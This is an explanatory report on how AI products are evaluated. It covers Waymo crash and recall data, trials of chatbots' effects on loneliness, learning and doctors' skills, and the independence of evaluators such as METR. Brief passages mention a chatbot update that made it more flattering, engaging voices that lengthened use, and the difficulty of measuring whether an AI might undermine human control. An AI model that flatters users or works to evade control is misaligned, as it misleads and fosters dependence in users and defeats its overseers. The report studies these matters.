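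In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving within 30 seconds of the impact. These reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless miles rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 reports per million miles.

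Nobody publishes the total driverless mileage for a calendar year, so the team estimated it from an industry association's figures and milestones announced by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. The 2025 figure depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, for which the team averaged two estimates, 49 and 68 per cent. The lower share alone gives a rate of about 4.4 per million miles, and the higher share alone gives about 7.5. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate fell under either estimate, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

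The incident count and the mileage must also cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, which alone could make the rate too high.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found further ways to misread the federal crash reports. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while its former rival Cruise entered "Remote", so selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor measure of crash severity, because fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159.

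The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. It followed the companies' wording even though Jang had told it to rely on the points of contact.

Jang compared types of crash, which avoided the need for mileage data. How often other drivers hit a car from behind roughly indicates how much that car is on the road. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. If driverless cars brake abruptly and so get hit more often, this comparison makes them look safer than they are, although Jang found no sign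 of that. The method also cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
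|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts all its crashes in the federal reports, regardless of fault. It builds the comparison rates for human drivers from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. A national average would be misleading because the injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

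Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one vehicle from Waymo's fleet. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing the rate of crashed Waymos with the rate of human crashes therefore makes Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it should.

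Some of Waymo's choices improve its result. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent. But Waymo made no such adjustment for airbag deployments, and its advantage there is also 82 per cent.

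Driverless taxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that the car was empty in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, a smaller share of the driverless ones injured someone, and empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, which makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the difference in crash rates.

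The figure for serious injuries is uncertain because it is based on few crashes. A 95 per cent reduction with 55 fewer crashes means that Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Given chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm each case, and it lists the case as unknown until it gets one.

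Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test them separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 7 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without one. Under the rule of three, even a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 300 million miles to show an improvement over human drivers.

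The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is right for a city that wants to know whether Waymo makes its streets safer, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison. Waymo says that no public source covers taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Chen and Shladover made a narrower comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco in 2024.

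Anyone can download Waymo's mileage, crash identifiers and human crash rates and repeat the calculation. But Waymo supplies the mileage and chooses which results to put first. Waymo (2025) wrote in its release notes that it had changed the page to focus on the most severe outcomes. This focus is reasonable because severe crashes matter most and are recorded more completely. The minor crashes are still in the downloads, but fewer people will look there.

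### Insurance claims and outside researchers

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles*, by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline from human drivers. Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26, according to Human Progress' *Waymo Is Safer than Even the Most Advanced Human-Driven Vehicles*. The reductions, 88 and 92 per cent, were only slightly smaller in a comparison with newer cars.

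The study counted only two injury claims, and both were still open. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be as small as about 72 per cent, which would still be large. The study covers claims by other people against the driver's insurer, so it largely misses crashes in which a driverless car behaved oddly but the other driver was liable. Waymo's own crash rates include those crashes. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as an unpaid partnership with Waymo, so Swiss Re had no fee at stake but was not fully independent of Waymo.

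The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, produced a more independent study. According to Jang, Teoh and colleagues found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. The institute still needed Waymo's mileage data, and Teoh had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But an institute funded by insurers has good reason to want an accurate figure. Its figure, the claims and Waymo's own analysis all suggest a large reduction in ordinary crashes on city streets.

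### The recalls of 2026

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. Some of its most visible failures in 2026 occurred on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported in June that Waymo was recalling nearly 3,900 cars after some had driven past signs for closed ramps in Arizona and California.

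The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. It then recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, though it did not yet have a final remedy.

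None of these eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would add nothing to a crash rate. Nobody has published a rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes, so the incidents also cannot show whether Waymo enters them more often than people do. The count is still enough to show a fault that needs fixing.

A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then stopped detecting him. Waymo had already updated the software by 6 November.

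Waymo's school-bus violations show what independent data can add. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were passing stopped buses with flashing red lights. It said it had updated every affected car by November. But Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six. Waymo answered that it had received no school-bus citations since March. A violation leads to a citation only if a police officer issues one, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a school's own record of what the car did.

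### Four mismatches and the "evaluation contract"

Lin and colleagues argue that people often go wrong by using such data to support comparisons they were never collected for. They describe four ways this happens. As a remedy, they propose an *evaluation contract*, a statement written before anyone interprets the data that sets out the claim and what would have to be true for the data to support it.

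| Mismatch | Example from driverless cars | What the contract must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the outcome measured is not the quality claimed | Driving into a closed lane without hitting anything does not affect an injury rate | The quality under judgement, and why the outcome represents it |
| Exposure: the opportunities for harm differ or are unknown | Crash reports nearly doubled in a year while mileage roughly tripled | The denominator, such as miles, users or hours |
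| Domain: the conditions studied are not those in the claim | Waymo's results come from city streets with hardly any snow | The places, people and conditions that the claim covers |
| Capture and governance: somebody's choices shape the record | Companies write the crash descriptions and supply the mileage | How events enter the record, who has access, and who chose the comparison |

Waymo's published methods already meet much of this standard. They define the outcomes, mileage, roads and human benchmark. They support a claim about injuries per mile on the city streets where Waymo operates, but not the broader claim that its cars are safer than human drivers everywhere.

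Lin and colleagues accept company involvement in this work but ask for open methods, outside audits and independent replication. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a real product. A contract gives critics something specific to dispute, but it can't ensure that a company's mileage figures are accurate or its definitions fair.

Wren would be harder to evaluate than a taxi. Suppose its company claims that adults who start using Wren are no more likely than similar adults to be admitted to hospital with psychosis within a year. The rate for Wren users would be the number of these admissions divided by the total time for which the evaluators followed everyone who started using it. The contract would have to specify which versions those people used. Hospitals have the admission records, and the company has the list of users. If the company deletes the records of people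 who quit, nobody can reconstruct that list later. Lin and colleagues therefore want developers and regulators to decide before launch what data a future evaluation will need, and to collect it from the first day.

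## How can an effect be traced to the product and not to its users?

Suppose evaluators have a complete list of Wren's users and find that they are lonelier than other adults. Wren may have made them lonely by filling evenings they used to spend with friends. But lonely people may also be more likely to sign up, or a divorce may have led someone both to become lonely and to sign up. Researchers call the problem *confounding* when something other than the product could explain a difference between users and non-users.

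The gap between the two groups is the sum of an effect and a difference that would have existed anyway:

$$\bar{L}_{\text{users}} - \bar{L}_{\text{others}} = (\bar{L}_{\text{users}} - \bar{L}^{0}_{\text{users}}) + (\bar{L}^{0}_{\text{users}} - \bar{L}_{\text{others}})$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is average loneliness, and $\bar{L}^{0}_{\text{users}}$ is the counterfactual, the users' average loneliness without Wren. Suppose a survey finds that users score 50 on a 100-point scale and others score 40. Wren could have made users more or less lonely and the survey result would be the same. If they would have scored 45 without Wren, it made them lonelier by 5 points, but if they would have scored 55, it made them less lonely by 5 points, although they are still lonelier than everyone else.

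### Following people over time

A cause has to come before its effect, so it helps to question the same people repeatedly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. It found some evidence that people who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more for company, and that people who used them more felt lonelier later. The second result rested on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

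Even when people start using a product before an effect appears, something else may have caused both. Someone whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March and be much lonelier in June, after moving out.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive use reported lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of the link. Because the team surveyed users itself, the company had no control over the answers. But the second survey measured current use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so it can't show which changed first. The same pattern would appear if unhappy people avoided others and talked to characters instead. Nearly two-thirds of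 the original group had also dropped out.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Random assignment, as in an A/B test, reduces confounding by bringing the second bracket in the formula close to zero, but only for whatever the researchers assign at random.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising less. Because all nine groups used ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change, and they mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

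Heavier users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that people with poorer social lives at the outset tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. The differences in outcome were also small, with a coefficient for daily use of 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4.

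Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, and voice users ended up a little less lonely and less dependent. But Fang and colleagues got this result after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices had increased. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking, an analysis that compares people who talked for the same amount of time will miss that harm.

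Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the study. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so the results would leave out a person who stayed away because the chatbot upset them. The average participant used it for just over five minutes a day, about the required minimum, so the trial contains little information about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

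OpenAI set up the accounts and removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. Participants answered the questionnaires through a separate survey service. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The arrangement gave the researchers access that outsiders rarely get, including specially configured versions of ChatGPT and full records of what people said to it.

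Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs of emotional engagement such as pet names or requests for support. In an initial sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear sign that voice made people more emotional. They infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. The trial's set topics may have dampened such behaviour, but the difference largely disappeared under random assignment, which is a strong reason to be wary of inferring a product's effects from logs alone, even with millions of conversations.

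### A trial that varied warmth

A later British trial avoided some of these problems by randomising the feature people worry about, in this case the model's warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and alter, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. The team, mainly from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the model itself, so it did not need a producer's permission or logs.

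People found the warmer versions more engaging, by 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation but only 4 by the twentieth. They also became more attached over that time and reported more sadness when conversations ended. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (95 per cent interval of ±0.05 standard deviations) or on social health, which included loneliness. A company that tested the warm version for only a day would have overestimated how much people would like it a month later and learned nothing about the attachment.

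This trial also had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,506 people who had a single conversation and then none for a month, but did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. Llama 3.1 is much smaller than the models behind leading commercial chatbots, and participants talked to it for only five to ten minutes at a time.

### When practice scores rose and exam scores fell

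An experiment in a Turkish high school shows why an evaluator should choose which outcome to measure independently of the producer. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for mathematics practice (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). One group worked without AI, one used an ordinary ChatGPT-style assistant, and one used a version that gave hints but not answers. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. The students then took a test without AI.

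| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with students without AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

These figures, from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, are relative changes. If a student working alone would have solved 40 of 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, the ordinary assistant would have raised the practice result to about 59 and lowered the test score to about 50.

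The test showed that one assistant did harm and that the other left students no better or worse off than they would have been without it. A producer that measured correct answers during use would have judged both successful, the tutor especially. Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either, because those who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they could learn with it, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

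OpenAI did not set or mark the test, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the result came from weaker students choosing the chatbot. The main doubt is how widely the result applies, because the study covered one school, one subject and a few sessions, using 2023 technology. Students who used a chatbot for a whole year might learn to use it better or rely on it more. Each class also received a single version, so a good or bad teacher could affect a whole class's result, and fifty classes provide less information than 1,000 individually assigned students would.

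Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools, also accepts in its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general-purpose chatbots without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking. FutureEd, an education policy organisation, describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental effort that learning requires.

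### Taking the chatbot away

By 2026, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, which left few suitable newcomers for a trial. Researchers can instead ask existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, which gave the team usage data without OpenAI's help.

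The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also met more people face to face, and some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of the chatbot. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered again.

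This is the most direct test of whether ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier, but the result is fragile. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If the true effect is much smaller, estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be exaggerated. In the two-week group 14 per cent dropped out, against 26 per cent in the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for complying and the one-day group only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up chatbots for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. People who would not give up AI for $40 a week could not take part, which probably excluded some of the most attached users.

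### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

One kind of side effect is that people lose skills while software helps them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, had introduced software for spotting bowel polyps. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared this share in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, counting only examinations done *without* it.

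The rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced. The records came from the clinics and measured something the software's makers would have had little reason to look for, since a product test compares results with the software switched on.

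A before-and-after comparison mixes the product's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. In the study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the later examinations that used the software, which is also below the old rate, so either the software failed to make up for the lost skill or something besides skill had changed.

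Clinics that never bought the software could help to separate these explanations. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the detection rates before and after in the clinics that adopted it, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the rates on the same dates in similar clinics that did not, the estimated effect is

$$D = (A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

Researchers call this *difference in differences*. If detection in the other clinics had fallen by 3 points over the same months, the software could account for only 3 of the 6 points lost in Poland. The method assumes that detection would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of clinics. A sudden rush of patients at one set would make that assumption false.

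The Polish result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance wherever such software is in use. It is weaker evidence that the software caused the whole fall, and it does not show whether the fall harmed patients.

### Sudden changes to a companion

In a *natural experiment*, something outside the researchers' control abruptly changes people's exposure to a product, for reasons unrelated to how those people were doing. Updates to AI companions are sometimes close to natural experiments. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and paying adults in other countries lost it too. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which had a less warm tone.

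*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts expressing such loss, about 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

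Neither company controlled the posts, and the timing makes it hard to believe that thousands of people happened to become unhappy in the same week for private reasons. The number of people affected is much less clear. If a forum has 13 negative posts out of 100, and upset users add 40 more while everybody else posts as before, the negative share rises to 38 per cent. A few prolific users could write those 40 posts. De Freitas stresses that Reddit users are not typical and that his team measured language and made no clinical assessment.

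The study also measured the effect of taking a companion away from people attached to it, which is different from the effect of having had one, because people can grieve for a companion that did them good. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can bring real benefits, and that the risk is users' vulnerability to what the company does next. OpenAI had reason to make its chatbot less flattering after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so the distress over GPT-5 may have been a side effect of reducing an earlier one, flattery.

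Gradual launches can provide better natural experiments than sudden ones, because people who don't yet have the product serve as a comparison group. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that used Facebook's spread from one American campus to the next to estimate its effect on students' mental health. Chatbots mostly launched everywhere at once, but new features are often released gradually.

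### The dispute over short trials

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that researchers trust experiments too much, particularly short ones in which people stop using something. If long-time users of a language-learning app stopped for a week, they would still speak the language, and someone who read the trial naively would conclude that the app had taught them almost nothing. The team calls this *hysteresis*, meaning that removing a cause does not return things to how they were. An experiment on X found an effect on people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, but none on people who switched back.

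The length of a trial can even reverse its result. Smokers who quit become irritable and gain weight at first, so a two-week trial could make smoking look healthy. Similarly, a student who never learned to plan an essay will not learn how in two weeks without ChatGPT.

Effects can also spread between people. In one Facebook experiment, a message about voting led to about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and a further 280,000 through their friends. Comparing individuals who did and did not see the message would have missed most of these votes. Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI while most of their friends presumably kept using it. If a whole office gave it up, colleagues would ask each other more questions, and the effect on loneliness might be larger.

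Researchers who trust trials most can reply that the alternatives have a worse record. Adjusting for age, income and past loneliness accounts only for measured differences, and the voice chats show how misleading data from natural use can be. A report by the American National Academies on teenagers and social media concluded that longitudinal evidence could not establish causes, while teams working with Meta argued that their experiments could "rule out" moderate or large effects of its platforms on outcomes such as polarisation. These researchers can also object that an unmeasured long-term effect might be zero as well as large, and that a critic who dismisses every finding of no effect because the study was too short or too small makes the claim of harm untestable.

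That last objection is a good reason to demand better trials before relying on correlations. But "rule out" is too strong for an experiment lasting a few weeks. A trial like Zhao and colleagues' can help a person decide whether to take a break from AI, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept. It cannot show what five years of chatbots have done to a generation of students. For questions like that, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend longer experiments that assign whole groups, such as online communities or towns. Technology companies have long used similar methods in their own product tests, so the main obstacles are cost and access.

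### Combining imperfect studies

Several weak studies can make a strong case if they would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a study is three times as likely to show harm when the harm is real as when it is not. If harm initially seems as likely as not, one study showing harm raises the probability to 75 per cent, and a second with unrelated weaknesses raises it to 90 per cent. If the second study has the same weaknesses as the first, the probability stays close to 75 per cent. Ten more surveys finding that lonely people use chatbots would therefore add very little.

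Trials on loneliness have used several comparisons. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues ran experiments lasting from one session to seven days. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

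| Trial | What it compared | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | AI companion with control conditions | One session to 7 days | Lower with the companion |
| Trial of 183 people | AI companion with word games | 21 days | No overall difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice with text | 28 days | Slightly lower with voice, after adjusting for time spent |
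| Kirk and colleagues | Warm chatbot with cold chatbot | 4 weeks | No detectable difference in social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI with one day without | 2 weeks | Slightly lower without AI |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot conversation can comfort someone that evening even if a habit of asking the chatbot leads to fewer conversations with other people over the month. Together, the trials make it unlikely that a few weeks of moderate use has a large effect on the average adult's loneliness in either direction. They are compatible with a small harm from spending less time with other people, which the two long surveys also suggest. The surveys are open to confounding and the withdrawal trial mostly is not, so their agreement is some evidence that this harm is real.

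The evidence that unrestricted chatbots can harm learning is stronger than the evidence that AI reduces doctors' skills. A randomised experiment found a sizeable effect on an objective test, the effect has an obvious mechanism, and it disappeared when the chatbot stopped giving away answers. The effect on doctors is plausible, but comparison clinics are needed to attribute it to AI.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If Wren made 1 user in 100 lonelier by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for any trial in the table to detect. Phang and colleagues found that a small group accounted for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT, and they recommend studying such people directly. It would be unethical to assign volunteers to talk to a chatbot for six hours a day, but researchers could take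 people who already do, offer a random subset help in cutting down, and compare them a year later with those not offered it.

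## What makes an evaluator independent?

A year-long study of heavy chatbot users would need money, staff and probably some of the company's records. If the company supplies any of these, readers will want to know what it can do to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The best place to look is the evaluator's contract, because independence depends on a few conditions that readers can check.

| Condition | What to check | What goes wrong when it is missing |
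|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chose the evaluator and its staff | The company picks people whose methods tend to suit it |
| Payment | Who sets and pays the fee, and what else the evaluator sells | Bad news costs the evaluator future business |
| Scope | Who chose the questions, the users and the period | An honest study answers a harmless question |
| Access | Who decides which data, systems and staff the evaluator can see | The evaluator cannot tell what is missing |
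| Publication | Who can edit, delay or block the report | Bad findings appear late, without their evidence, or never |
| Termination | Who can end the work, and on what grounds | The evaluator softens its findings in order to stay |
| Checking | Whether anyone else repeats part of the work | Nobody can tell a careless evaluator from a good one |

A company can influence an evaluation's findings by controlling just one part of it, such as its scope. Suppose Wren's company hires a respected university team, pays it in advance and lets it publish everything, but asks only about adults in their first month of use. The team could do flawless work and never study a teenager who has talked to Wren every night for a year. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that customers may mistake such limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so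 she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors.

A fixed fee that the company cannot withhold does little damage to an evaluator's independence, but even a modest fee can matter a lot if the evaluator hopes to sell the same company other services. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from other work for Enron.

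An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it. METR, a non-profit that assesses the most advanced AI models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, and without that access it would have much less to report.

Delaying a report does more harm with AI than with most products. If Wren's company can hold back a report for six months, it can then truthfully say that the report describes a version nobody uses any more.

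### The Gujarat pollution audits

The strongest experimental evidence on these conditions comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had a new one:

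- The trial assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- A separate technical team went back and repeated about a fifth of the readings, again at random.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

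Checking a fifth of the readings is enough to make regular cheating risky. If an auditor falsifies $k$ readings, the chance that the technical team repeats at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.8^k$$

That is only 20 per cent for a single false reading, but 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but about 59 per cent actually did. Many of the reported readings sat just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

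The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The owners of those plants had reason to worry about an accurate report, because the regulator could order a plant to close.

The trial made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve if the plants still paid the auditors directly. It does show that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can determine whether they tell the truth, and evaluators other than Indian pollution auditors probably respond to such pressure too. The drug trials that favour their sponsors suggest the same, though more subtly.

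Other features of the trial do not carry over to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditing firms. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and few organisations can assess them, so a random draw would often pick an evaluator who already knows the company well. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator with real powers, whereas most evaluators of AI companies report to the company and the public.

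A bigger difference between chimney emissions and AI risks is how well they can be measured. Chimney emissions have a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the reading a few weeks later. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and worries that talk of "auditing" such risks is premature.

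Effects on users fall somewhere in between. A second team could relabel a random fifth of the conversations in a study, or reinterview a fifth of the participants. Honest assessors would still disagree on some cases, as the paired clinicians did on nearly three in ten reports of chatbot delusions. A checker would therefore have to look for an evaluator whose errors are all in the same direction. Better incentives also cannot supply data that nobody collected. Gujarat's auditors could have found the truth by using their instruments, but an evaluator of Wren may have no way to trace the people who quit.

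### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor whose access to a company's staff, systems or documents is similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use the company's equipment and offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions.

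An assessment that METR published in November shows how much a right to redact can matter. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers examined internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

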